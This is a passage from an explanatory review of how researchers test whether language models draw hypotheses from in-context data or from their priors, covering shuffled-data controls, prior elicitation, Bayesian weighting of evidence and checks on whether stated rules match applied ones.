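Without results, a model can rely on its prior, which for GPT-6 Astra was right 69 percent of the time on NAS-Bench-201. Shuffled results look like evidence but point in arbitrary directions. In the earlier example of the two rules for hotel reviews, two contrary labels overturned odds of 19 to 1, and they would have had the same effect if shuffling had put them there. Precision with shuffled results was 19 percent, not far above the 11 percent that random claims would reach, so the model evidently relied more on the shuffled results than on its prior.

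The lead over shuffled results therefore overstates how much the data help. Of the 1.40 lead on NAS-Bench-201, 0.89 is the benefit of real results over none, and 0.51 is the harm from shuffled ones. Both parts are evidence that the model uses the data.

Claude Opus 5.5 was tested with a finer series of controls on NAS-Bench-201. Its precision was 75 percent with exact results, 71 with simulated noise, 69 with twice the noise, 65 with results from briefly trained networks and 58 with shuffled results. With the results withheld, it was 79 percent. The steady fall in precision as the data got worse suggests that Opus used the data, although comparing precision only between exact and withheld results would suggest that it had ignored them.

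If a model does not use its examples, shuffling their labels should not affect its score. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL models 32 demonstrations with shuffled labels on simple pictures. The 235-billion-parameter model's score fell from 81.1 percent without demonstrations to 57.5 percent with them, while the 2-billion-parameter model's score barely changed, from 63.7 to 63.4 percent.

Removing the examples does more harm than shuffling them in some settings. *Watch and Learn* (2026) describes vision models trained to infer a rule from demonstrations. Shuffling the answers or the images lowered their accuracy by 33 to 52 points, and removing the demonstrations lowered it by 42 to 63. This is probably because the demonstrations were the main indication of the task, so without them the models had no useful prior to rely on. Yang and Shi's prompts, by contrast, always explained the benchmark.

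Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026), in *HypoKG*, shuffled the evidence that models were given for writing biomedical hypotheses. Six models received a chain of biochemical steps from an enzyme to a rare disease and proposed a mechanism. Other models rated how well the available evidence supported the claims, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.81 with the chain in order, 2.58 with only the enzyme and the disease, and 2.01 with the steps shuffled (on a slightly smaller set of chains). The raters knew what kind of information each model had received, so part of the drop may mean only that a scrambled chain supports very little. The hypotheses written without the chain scored highest on overall quality, at 16.7 out of 25 against about 15 with it.

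### More drafts in place of data

GPT-6 Astra used the data on HPOBench but did not need it. Yang and Shi also asked it for 40 claims in a single request, with no probes, and had it keep the ten most likely to be true. R differed from the runs with real results by 0.09, well within the margin of error, and the single request used 11,000 tokens instead of 17,400.

The likely explanation is that the model's prior knowledge already covered most of the information in the probes. When it rated the HPOBench claims without data, it ranked a true claim above a false one 95 percent of the time. A request for ten claims draws on only part of that knowledge, and repeating the request mostly produces the same claims. Four requests for ten produced 14 distinct claims, while one request for 40 produced about 25. On NAS-Bench-201, real results still scored 0.88 higher in R than the larger request, but their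 precision was 50 percent, compared with 82 percent for the larger request, so this was not an improvement by Yang and Shi's rule. A prior-only baseline that asks for ten hypotheses once may be too weak to show what a model could propose without data.

Yang and Shi's main positive result also involves no data. Sonnet drafted 30 claims about NAS-Bench-201 and was then asked, in a second request, to keep ten that it considered likely but expected other models to doubt. R was 1.77 higher than when Sonnet was asked for ten claims directly, and precision rose from 79 to 83 percent. The gain disappeared when Sonnet was told to keep the ten most likely claims instead. Sonnet does not seem to have followed the original instruction as worded. In its own blind ratings, it put only 27 percent of the claims it kept at 55 percent or higher, compared with 45 percent of those it dropped. However Sonnet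 chose, it used no data, so a high R does not show that a hypothesis came from examples.

However, the gain depends largely on about ten recurring claims, and it is not statistically reliable when Sonnet's own ratings replace the panel's. The largest single contribution came from avoiding the claim about connections 2 and 0 that is false by 0.07 of a point. The panel gave that claim a probability of 0.97, so each run that proposed it lost nearly a full point.

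### Following the probes into error

On NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet's precision fell from 79 percent without probes to 45 percent with real probe results. To find out why, Yang and Shi compared the direction the probes supported with Sonnet's prior, meaning the direction it had favoured in its blind ratings. The two conflicted for 37 percent of its claims, and Sonnet followed the probes in 92 percent of those cases. Only 24 percent of the claims were true where the probes and the prior conflicted, compared with 56 percent where they agreed.

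The probes were accurate but unrepresentative, because each one measured a single network and a claim is about an average over thousands. Only 30 percent of the conflicting claims concerned a combination with a real effect in either direction, not much higher than the 23 percent among all combinations. When there was an effect, the claims usually got its direction right. Sonnet mistakenly treated the quirks of individual networks as general rules. Only 5 percent of Opus's claims were in conflict.

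On HPOBench, Sonnet followed conflicting probes only 11 percent of the time when the prompt described each result as coming from a single training run. When Yang and Shi removed that wording, the share rose to 42 percent, and precision fell by 6 points. On NAS-Bench-201, they added a true warning that each result came from a single network, and Sonnet followed the probes as often as before. Sonnet seems to discount evidence described as noisy, but not evidence described as unrepresentative, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

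Sonnet's precision rose from 44 to 60 percent when it was asked to propose only claims that its own knowledge also supported, but this was still below its precision with no data. On this benchmark, a hypothesis that Sonnet took from the data against its own prior was less likely to be true than one that the data and the prior both supported.

### A gain that came from the scoring

Yang and Shi did not start with R. Their first metric counted a claim as a surprising truth if it was true and the panel had put it below 50 percent. They asked the panel only how likely a change was to have a *higher* effect under the condition, and took the probability of "lower" as 100 minus that answer. But there is a third possibility, that the condition makes no real difference, so

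100 − P(higher) = P(lower) + P(no difference).

Suppose a panel member assigns a probability of 25 percent to "higher", 5 percent to "lower" and 70 percent to "no difference". The metric gives "lower" a probability of 75 percent. If "lower" is true, it counts as expected by the panel, although the member considered it very unlikely.

More than half of the true claims on each benchmark were of the "lower" kind, and none of these could count as surprising. Reading results led the models to propose more "higher" claims, the only ones that could score. For Opus on NAS-Bench-201, the share of "higher" claims rose from 27 to 53 percent, which accounted for 1.02 of an apparent gain of 1.04 surprising truths per run. The false gain passed three rounds of pre-registered tests before an outside audit pointed to the flaw. Pre-registration had stopped Yang and Shi from changing the metric to suit the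 results, but it could not ensure that the metric was right. When they asked the panel about all three outcomes and rescored the four combinations of Claude model and benchmark, the gain disappeared in three and was inconclusive in the fourth.

R depends on which models are on the panel. On NAS-Bench-201, Opus gained almost nothing from real results (0.19) when the panel was Haiku and Sonnet, but it gained 0.90 when GPT-6 Astra was added. Opus has more prior knowledge of these networks than the two smaller Claude models, so even the claims it made without data were surprising relative to that panel, and the data could add little. The comparison of real with shuffled results for GPT-6 Astra is more robust. It held under all 14 ways of calibrating the panel that Yang and Shi tried, while the comparison with withheld results held under 11 on one benchmark and 12 on the other.

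Both benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen the tables or papers about them. They could draw on such memories in every condition, so memory can't easily explain why they did better with real results than with results withheld. But it probably makes the runs without data look better than they would on a new subject. The probes on NAS-Bench-201 also measure almost exactly the quantity that determines whether a claim is true, which is rare in real research. The controls for GPT-6 Astra were pre-registered, but the analysis of conflicting claims, the division of R into credit and cost, and the comparison of Opus's controls on R all came after the results were in.

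### Withdrawing the evidence for a single answer

Averages over 24 runs can show that the data mattered without showing which claims came from the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested individual answers. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets of gene activity in single cells and altered copies of each dataset, removing the evidence for the right answer from one copy and making another support a different option. They confirmed each change with a statistic chosen in advance. They also rewrote every file in the same way, because an agent in an early trial had discovered a swap from a file name left in a header.

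Agents running Claude models answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 percent with no data. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the same agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was missing, and switched to the other option when the evidence was reversed. By that standard, accuracy was 41 percent. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was absent from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Multiple-choice questions make this kind of elimination easy because removing the evidence for one option leaves the evidence against the others in place.

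These agents stuck to their priors too much, whereas Sonnet had followed its probes too readily. The strength of the prior probably explains much of the difference, because textbooks list which genes mark which cells, but few people have written about how two connections in a benchmark network interact. The results of replacing the gene names with codes in ten of the questions support this explanation. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, near chance, while accuracy with the data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent.

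## Measuring the prior and how far the examples move it

The strength of the prior may explain why Zhang and Li's agents resisted their data and Sonnet did not, but neither study measured it. Measuring the prior requires a score for how plausible each hypothesis is to the model before it sees the demonstrations. Measuring the effect of the demonstrations also requires a score for each hypothesis afterwards.

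These numbers can also help show whether a model ignored the examples or used them and found that they agreed with its prior. Suppose a model proposes the praise rule both with and without the hotel reviews. If the reviews raise its odds for praise over price from 3:1 to 50:1, the model used them and they confirmed its prior. If the odds stay at 3:1, the model may have ignored the reviews, or the reviews may fit both rules equally well. A researcher can tell which if they know how far the reviews should have moved the odds.

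### The number game

That calculation is easiest in the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999. A computer program produces whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player judges which other numbers it would produce. Suppose it produces 93, 43, 83 and 53. The rule could be "odd numbers", which has 50 members, or "numbers ending in 3", which has 10.

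If the program picks at random from the members of its rule, a rule h with |h| members gives n fitting examples the probability

P(D | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

and gives zero to any set that contains a number outside the rule. The likelihood ratio for the narrower rule is therefore (1/10)⁴ ÷ (1/50)⁴ = 5⁴, or 625 to 1. A player who began at 20 to 1 for "odd" should end at 625/20, or about 31 to 1, for "ends in 3". Psychologists call this preference for small rules the size principle. Intuitively, a program that produced odd numbers at random would come up with four in a row ending in 3 only once in 625 tries, which would be a suspicious coincidence.

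The result depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picked the four numbers without regard to the rule and the program then accepted them, acceptance was certain under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 20 to 1 for "odd". Labelled hotel reviews are usually chosen this way, because someone collects the reviews and then labels them. A researcher who applied the size principle to them would wrongly conclude that the model had underused its examples.

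### What people and models did

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2023 and 2024 with 606 people who had played the game in an earlier experiment. For each set of one to four numbers, the researchers asked about every number from 1 to 100 and checked which of 33 rules best matched the yes and no answers. People favoured the smallest fitting rule more strongly as the number of examples grew. With a plain prompt, the models mostly did not, and GPT-4o improved only slightly at three and four examples. The results were similar for a version with 500 cities, where {Austin, Dallas, Houston} suggests Texas more than the United States.

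GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge. It scored 0.98 out of 1 when asked directly whether particular numbers were odd, prime, divisible by 4 and so on. Padmanabhan and colleagues then put this knowledge into the prompt, listing the properties of each example and of the number in question before asking for a yes or no. This brought GPT-4o's answers close to people's. For 93, 43, 83 and 53, it strongly favoured "ends in 3", as people did. Asking it to reason about the rule first had a similar effect. The other four models benefited less consistently.

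The models may have failed with the plain prompt because they tend to answer yes, rather than because they had a strong prior for broad rules. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85 percent of the questions, compared with 24 percent for people. A model that says yes to all 100 numbers has an F1 score of 0.67 against "odd" and 0.18 against "ends in 3", so a habit of saying yes looks like a belief in the broad rule. The success with the richer prompt is also ambiguous, because a model could succeed by saying yes whenever the new number has every listed property that the examples share, without weighing how many numbers fit each rule. The study shows that naming the candidate properties changes the models' behaviour a great deal, but yes and no answers don't reveal the odds behind them.

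### Asking for a probability

Asking the model for its odds takes the least compute, since it needs only one short request per hypothesis. It works with any model, but the question has to be exact. "How likely is it that the program produces odd numbers?" is too loose, because a program that produces only numbers ending in 3 also produces odd numbers. The researcher has to ask how likely it is that the program can produce every odd number and nothing else.

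Even then, the answers may not form a probability distribution. Filbry and colleagues check this with bets. If a model gives 60 percent to one outcome and 50 percent to another, and the two can't both happen, someone could sell it a bet paying $1 on each outcome, collect $1.10 in total, and never pay out more than $1. They ask about related events both in separate chats and in the same chat, because a model may be consistent only when its earlier answers are in the context. The options also have to cover every possibility, which they did not in Yang and Shi's first metric.

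*BASIL* (2025) describes a fuller version, in which a model gives the probability of a claim X, of some evidence E, of X given E, of E given X, and of E given not-X. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior that the other answers imply. If a model puts X at 60 percent, E at 50 percent, and E given X at 90 percent, the implied posterior is 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 108 percent, which the method caps at 100. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models give more consistent sets of answers.

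For a hypothesis about the size of an effect, the researcher needs a distribution over many values. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi's *AutoElicit* (2024) prompts a model, which gives a best guess and a standard deviation for how strongly each feature predicts an outcome, such as a urinary infection. Because the answers vary with wording, it uses 100 differently worded requests for each task and combines the results.

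The standard deviation a model states for its prediction can be nearly meaningless. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, asked GPT-4o to predict the correlation for each of 2,096 pairs of real variables. It gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74 percent of them, and for 46 of 50 pairs whose names were random strings and so carried no information. Only 49 percent of the true correlations fell inside its 95 percent intervals. When asked, GPT-4o cited an assumed sample of 100 cases, for which 0.1 is about the right sampling error. The 0.1 apparently described how much a correlation varies from sample to sample instead of the uncertainty of the prediction.

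### Reading the probabilities from the tokens

Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. Gong and Castro Fernandez used these probabilities to get a distribution from a single answer. They asked GPT-4o for one correlation coefficient and recorded the most probable tokens at each position, such as a minus sign or the digits 69, 60 and 70. They then listed every valid number that these tokens can form, multiplied the token probabilities for each, and rescaled the results to sum to one. Finally, they spread each value into a bell curve with a width of 0.4, the width that best fitted 300 other known correlations.

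The most probable value had the right sign for 78.8 percent of pairs and was off by 0.26 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 95 percent intervals contained 89.2 percent of the true values. The predictions also changed with context. For each of 84 pairs whose sign the model had predicted correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scenario that should reverse the relationship, and the researchers checked each scenario by hand. The predicted sign changed for 95 percent of these pairs.

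These forecasts are good, but they don't quite represent the model's own beliefs. Without the fitted width, the intervals contained only 59.9 percent of the true values, so much of the appropriate uncertainty came from the researchers' calibration data. The correction is useful for predicting correlations, but the uncorrected version is also worth checking to see how firmly GPT-4o holds a belief. Multiplying the token probabilities is also an approximation, because they all come from one written answer. If the model wrote a positive number, the calculation for negative numbers uses digit probabilities that the model computed for a positive one.

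*What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) derives the prior from the model's next-word probabilities rather than from text it writes. The method gives the model an unfinished sentence such as "The impact of age on income is" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If these are 8 and 2 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is 1.39. The average of this logarithm over ten phrasings becomes the centre of the prior for that feature, and the standard deviation becomes its width. The result is the same on every run, but the method needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

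They tested these priors on 15 prediction tasks with unrepresentative training data. On average, the priors recovered 42 percent of the accuracy lost by training on such data. That figure counts the two tasks where the priors did harm as zero, and including those losses would reduce it to about 34 percent. On a power plant task, the model's priors recovered 1 percent of the loss, while a generic prior centred on zero recovered over 99 percent. The prior's width is part of the reason, because the model can be consistently wrong across all ten phrasings. The results also depend heavily on the set of phrasings. On stroke prediction, going from 10 phrasings to 15 lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.39, where 0.5 is chance.

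A third approach combines many prompts. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, treat the log odds in each prompt as the sum of a fixed prior, the evidence in that prompt and noise, and estimate the prior that fits best. To test this method, they showed small Gemma and Llama models random letters and asked how many places a cipher had shifted the alphabet. Random letters give no evidence for any of the 26 shifts over the others, but the models clearly favoured some shifts, and the favoured shifts differed between models. Some of this preference may be for the number tokens rather than the shifts themselves, much as Pan and colleagues' models associated "0" with "negative" before seeing any examples. Randomly relabelling the shifts would show how much of the preference comes from the tokens.

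### Letting the answers feed back

If a model's stated beliefs are unreliable, researchers can try to infer the prior from its guesses. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method psychologists use with people. They tell GPT-4 the age of a random man and ask how long he will live. If it answers 80, they draw a new age at random between 1 and 80 and ask again in a fresh prompt. After enough rounds, the starting age should no longer matter, and the answers should follow the model's prior for lifespans.

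The two rules from the number game show why this works. Suppose the prior odds are 20 to 1 in favor of "odd", and in each round the model is shown one number drawn from those that fit the rule it named last.

- After "odd", the number ends in 3 one time in five. That favours the narrow rule by 5 to 1, which brings the odds to 4 to 1 for "odd", so the model names "ends in 3" one time in five. The chance of switching is 1/5 × 1/5, or 4 percent.
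- After "ends in 3", the number always ends in 3, so the odds are again 4 to 1 for "odd" and the model switches back 80 percent of the time.

The model is 20 times as likely to switch from "ends in 3" to "odd" as the reverse, so in the long run it names "odd" 20 times as often as "ends in 3", which matches the prior. Each round should contain little data, because with four numbers per round the model would leave "ends in 3" only about once in 32 rounds, and a short chain would mostly reflect its starting hypothesis.

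Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity, or 1,200 requests, and estimated that the chains settled within 1 to 11 rounds. They then tested a recovered prior about causal strength by comparing Bayesian predictions based on it with new judgments by GPT-4. The recovered prior did only a little better than a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, its predictions correlated with GPT-4's judgments at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the flat prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, though the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error.

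The method requires the model to choose hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. If it always chose the likelier rule, it would propose "odd" in every round of the one-number game, and the chain would suggest certainty when the odds were only 20 to 1. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, raise this objection to one of Zhu and Griffiths' results. When GPT-4 was given ten coin flips and predicted the next hundred, the chains ended near all heads or all tails, which would be a strange prior for coins. But a model that repeats the proportion it was just given would produce the same pattern. After seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 in 100. The number of heads in the next ten flips varies by chance, and once a round is all heads or all tails, every later round is the same.

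Cui and Yu's test starts the chains from different values. GPT-4o-mini's final answers depended on the starting value, as they would if it were repeating proportions. Two Claude models and Llama-3.1-70B reached the same distribution from every start, and for the Claude models it was centred on fair coins. However, passing the test doesn't prove that a model has a real prior. GPT-4o, for example, always ended near all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck at the other end. Every model passed the test on lifespans. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so their explanation of its coin result is plausible but unconfirmed.

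### Belief before and after the evidence

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, measure the shift itself. Their system proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes code to test it, and asks GPT-4o whether the hypothesis is true, 30 times before it sees the test result and 30 times after. If k₀ of the n answers before and k₁ of the n answers after are "true", the average belief is

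before: (1 + k₀) / (2 + n)

after: (1 + k₀ + k₁) / (2 + 2n)

These are the means of two beta distributions, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far one is from the other. The system counts a discovery as surprising only if the average belief also crosses 50 percent.

If GPT-4o answers "true" 24 times before and 3 times after, its average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, and the result counts as a surprise. But if it answers "true" 30 times before and twice after, the average falls from 0.97 to 0.53, and the result does not count as a surprise. The second formula pools the old answers with the new ones, which already reflect the model's prior. This counts the prior twice, so the method can miss the largest reversals.

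People with degrees in science or engineering were surprised by about 67 percent of the discoveries that counted as surprising based on a measured change in GPT-4o's beliefs. When the system instead searched for results that GPT-4o labeled surprising, the figure was 11 percent. The measured change in belief is evidently a much better guide to what surprises people than the model's own label.

However, a surprising result does not necessarily mean that the hypothesis came from the data. Surprise measures how much the test result changed the model's confidence in a hypothesis it had already written. Among the surprises, GPT-4o had more often believed a hypothesis that the test contradicted than doubted one that the test supported. When the test contradicted its belief, the model may well have proposed something false from its prior.

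The prior also has to reflect everything else the model has been given. In a follow-up with GPT-5-mini, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured the prior again after showing the model up to 25 related findings from earlier in the same search. They also switched to a simpler measure, counting a surprise when the average answer moved by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Surprises fell by 37 percent, from 85 per run to 53. Experts agreed that earlier findings bore on 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. For hotel reviews, the equivalent precaution is to measure the prior with the full prompt, including the task description and any background, and leave out only the demonstrations.

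### Weighing the prior against the evidence

Once a researcher has the odds before and after, the remaining question is whether the examples moved them as far as they should have. A small change to Bayes' rule makes this measurable:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio.

A perfect Bayesian has a = 1 and b = 1. If b is near 0, the model ignores the examples, and if b is well above 1, it overreacts to them. If a is above 1, the model gives its prior too much weight, and if a is below 1, it gives the prior too little, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) uses a formula of this type to describe how learners judge the link between a cue and an outcome.

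To fit the weights, the researcher needs the model's odds for the same pair of rules after different numbers of examples. Suppose a model's prior odds in the number game favor "odd" by 20 to 1. The values in the last column below are invented.

| Numbers shown | Likelihood ratio for "ends in 3" | Odds under Bayes' rule | Model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 to 1 for "odd" | 4.9 to 1 for "odd" |
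| 2 | 25 | 1.25 to 1 for "ends in 3" | 2.2 to 1 for "odd" |
| 3 | 125 | 6.25 to 1 for "ends in 3" | about even |
| 4 | 625 | 31 to 1 for "ends in 3" | 2.3 to 1 for "ends in 3" |

In base-10 logarithms, each number should add 0.70 in favour of "ends in 3". The model's log odds rise by only 0.35 per number, so b is 0.5. Extending that line back to zero numbers gives log odds of 1.04 in favour of "odd", while the measured prior was 1.30, so a is 0.8. The model gives its prior slightly too little weight and the examples only half the weight they should have. After four numbers it names the right rule, so checking only its answer would not reveal either error.

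With a single pair of rules, any constant preference for one answer, such as the first option listed, is included in the estimate of a. The researcher should therefore use many pairs with different prior odds, swap the order of the options, and fit a and b to all the results by ordinary regression. Using a single value of b also assumes that every example counts equally. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations, so b is likely to fall as the prompt gets longer.

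The way a model reports its beliefs can also distort b. *AutoDiscovery* sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, which multiplies the log odds of a one-token answer by 1/0.7, or 1.43. Because this scales the measured prior and posterior equally, a model that weighed its examples perfectly would show a = 1 and b = 1.43, and would seem to overreact to them. A model that avoids extreme percentages would instead seem to neglect its examples. One remedy is to state the prior odds in the prompt instead of asking for them. The distortion then multiplies a and b by the same factor, so their ratio still shows whether the model gives more weight to the prior or the evidence.

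Outside games, the likelihood ratio has to be estimated, because nobody can calculate exactly how probable thirty hotel reviews are under each rule. The researcher has to assume an error rate for each rule or ask a model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) asks a model when forecasting real events, and allows a weight below 1 on each estimated likelihood to make the final probabilities better calibrated. If the estimated log likelihood ratios are twice their true size, a perfect reasoner will have a measured b of 0.5.

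### Which candidates, and which prior

All of this requires a list of hypotheses, and the list may itself come from the prior. Another rule that fits 93, 43, 83 and 53 is "ends in 3 and is above 40". Only six numbers satisfy it, so the examples are (10/6)⁴, or 7.7, times as likely under this rule as under "ends in 3". A model asked to list candidates before seeing any numbers would be unlikely to include it. If the rule's prior probability is a tenth of that for "ends in 3", leaving it out raises the posterior probability of "ends in 3" from 55 to 97 percent. The odds of "ends in 3" over "odd" stay at 31 to 1 whether or not the rule is listed, which is a good reason to report odds.

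A researcher can get a fairer list by pooling the hypotheses the model proposes with and without the examples, adding "some other rule", and measuring the prior and posterior for the whole list in fresh prompts. But listing a rule also prompts the model to consider it. Naming the relevant properties was enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour in the number game, so a model may rate a rule as quite plausible and still never propose it unaided. In Yang and Shi's study, GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap: it could recognise many more true claims than it proposed when asked for ten.

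Capstick and colleagues tested whether a model uses the prior it states. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to predict outcomes for made-up cases as if it were a linear formula, without giving it any examples, and worked out the weights its predictions implied. On five medical datasets, they compared these with the weights the model had stated, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.39. The implied weights were often close to zero, so the model had apparently stated knowledge that it failed to use. Newer models may be more consistent, but a stated prior needs this kind of check before it is treated as the one behind a model's proposals.

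The most direct measure for proposals is how often the model makes them. Suppose a rule about prices appears in 3 of 200 runs without the hotel reviews and in 90 of 200 with them. The odds of proposing it have risen from about 1 to 66 to 9 to 11, a factor of 54, which the researcher can compare with the likelihood ratio. This method takes hundreds of requests per hypothesis and works least well for the most interesting hypotheses. If the rule never appears without the reviews, the researcher can only set a lower limit on the factor.

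## Checking whether the stated hypothesis is the rule the model applies

A model's stated hypothesis can differ from the rule it applies, just as the weights GPT-3.5 Turbo stated differed from those it used to make predictions. For example, a model may label hotel reviews by price, as in its demonstrations, but write that positive reviews contain praise.

To check for this, the researcher puts the same demonstrations into two separate prompts, one asking the model to label new reviews and the other asking it to state the rule. The researcher then works out which label the stated rule gives each new review and compares it with the model's own label. A person or a program should apply the rule, because a model may correct a bad rule using its own knowledge, as happened with "add an s" for plurals.

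The new reviews must be ones that the familiar rule (praise) and the demonstrated rule (price) label differently. Suppose the two rules give the same label to 80 of 100 new reviews. If a model labels by price but states the praise rule, its labels would match its stated rule on those 80, and it would seem 80 percent consistent. Its labels would never match the stated rule on the other 20, which are positive reviews that don't mention a price and complaints that do.

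*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 small models trained to turn statements into questions. Every training sentence fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. All the models reached perfect accuracy on sentences that fitted both rules. The rules give different results for a sentence like "The dog that has barked will sleep." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the dog that barked will sleep?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that has barked sleep?" On sentences like this, the models split into two clusters, one for each rule.

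### Four possible results

| Labels follow | Stated rule follows | What this says about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Examples | It describes the labelling, and it came from the data |
| Examples | Prior | It misdescribes the labelling, which did use the data |
| Prior | Examples | The model found the pattern but does not label by it |
| Prior | Prior | It describes the labelling, but it is false of the data |

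The labels and the statement agree in the top and bottom rows, so agreement alone does not show that the examples contributed anything. A model that states the price rule but labels by praise is still useful to someone who wants new findings, since the hypothesis came from the reviews. Some labels or rules may fit neither pattern, and these need a separate count.

### Rules about strings of words

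Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans ran an early version of this test in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), most of it by June 2023. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule about strings of five words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". A model saw 64 strings labelled True or False and then either labelled another string or stated the rule.

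To find out which rule the model's labels followed, they altered the strings in 15 ways. For example, if the rule is "contains the word 'receive'", one alteration misspells the word as "recieve". A model that still answers True is following a looser rule. Half of the 64 examples contained alterations, but never the kind used in the string the model had to label. The table gives accuracy in percent on the three kinds of rule that each model classified best.

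| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Choosing the rule from two options | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 71.9 |

The larger GPT-3 labelled strings almost as well as GPT-4 but wrote the correct rule about a tenth as often. The comparison is a little unfair, because each model was tested on its own three kinds of rule and only GPT-4 had been trained to follow instructions. Sherburn and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3 further on labelling, until it was more than 90 percent accurate on both ordinary and altered strings for ten kinds of rule. When asked for the rule, it was right in none of 200 cases. For each kind of rule, they also tried training it on correct explanations of the other kinds, but this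 raised its score above zero on only three of the ten.

They also accepted an unexpected rule if it predicted the model's labels on a wide range of strings. This is the right standard because the aim is to find the rule the model applies, even if the researcher had a different one in mind.

Even a correct statement doesn't prove that the model applied the rule. As they point out, the sentence may just be the most likely text to follow such examples. A model could also label strings by the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and no test would reveal this unless one of the strings included the made-up word.

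### Right answers without the right rule

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examines the same question using lists of numbers. For example, one rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The models saw five examples and either stated the rule or transformed a new list. With lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 gave the right output 79 percent of the time and the right rule 44 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 68 and 41 percent. The gap appeared for nearly every model and format, but with lists of eight numbers, GPT-4 stated the right rule slightly more often than it gave the right output (46 against 42 percent).

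They conclude that the models rely on similar examples more than on rules. For instance, seeing [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] can help a model predict the output for [3, 4, 7]. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o was right 84 percent of the time when every number in each example was within 1 of the corresponding number in the test list. It was right 66 percent of the time with random examples, and 49 percent with examples in which every number was further away. When a model got one list right, its accuracy on very similar lists could exceed 90 percent, but in one setting it fell to around 50 percent across all lists.

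Similar examples help, but copying them can't fully explain the model's accuracy. The output for [3, 3, 7] is the wrong answer for [3, 4, 7], so the model still has to account for how a change in the input affects the output. The model also scores 49 percent when no example is close, which is high for predicting five exact numbers.

Part of the gap also comes from how the model was prompted. In a follow-up on lists, GPT-4o stated the right rule 46 percent of the time when given only instructions and 63 percent when the prompt included five solved problems. Its accuracy on outputs was 76 percent in both cases, so seeing examples of good answers closed more than half of the 30-point gap.

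Li and colleagues then added examples one at a time and found that the model usually produced the right output before it produced the right rule. They reason that a model that worked by rules would need the rule first. That argument holds only if the examples fit just one rule.

### How many examples settle a rule

The version space is the set of rules that fit every example so far. Suppose a review can contain praise, a price and a mention of breakfast, and is positive if it has every feature the rule requires. There are seven possible rules, of which three require a single feature, three require a pair, and one requires all three. The true rule is "mentions a price".

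| Review | Praise | Price | Breakfast | Label | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Positive | Praise; price; praise and price |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Negative | Praise; price; praise and price |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Negative | Price; praise and price |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Positive | Price |

A model that states "praise and price" after three reviews has made no mistake, because nothing it has seen rules that hypothesis out. The fourth review does rule it out, so stating it after that is an error. A researcher can't tell a model's error from a reasonable guess that happened to be wrong without demonstrations that identify the rule.

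Demonstrations identify a rule only relative to a list of candidates. There are eight possible kinds of review, and the table gives labels for four. If any rule is allowed, the other four could each have either label, so 2⁴ = 16 rules still fit.

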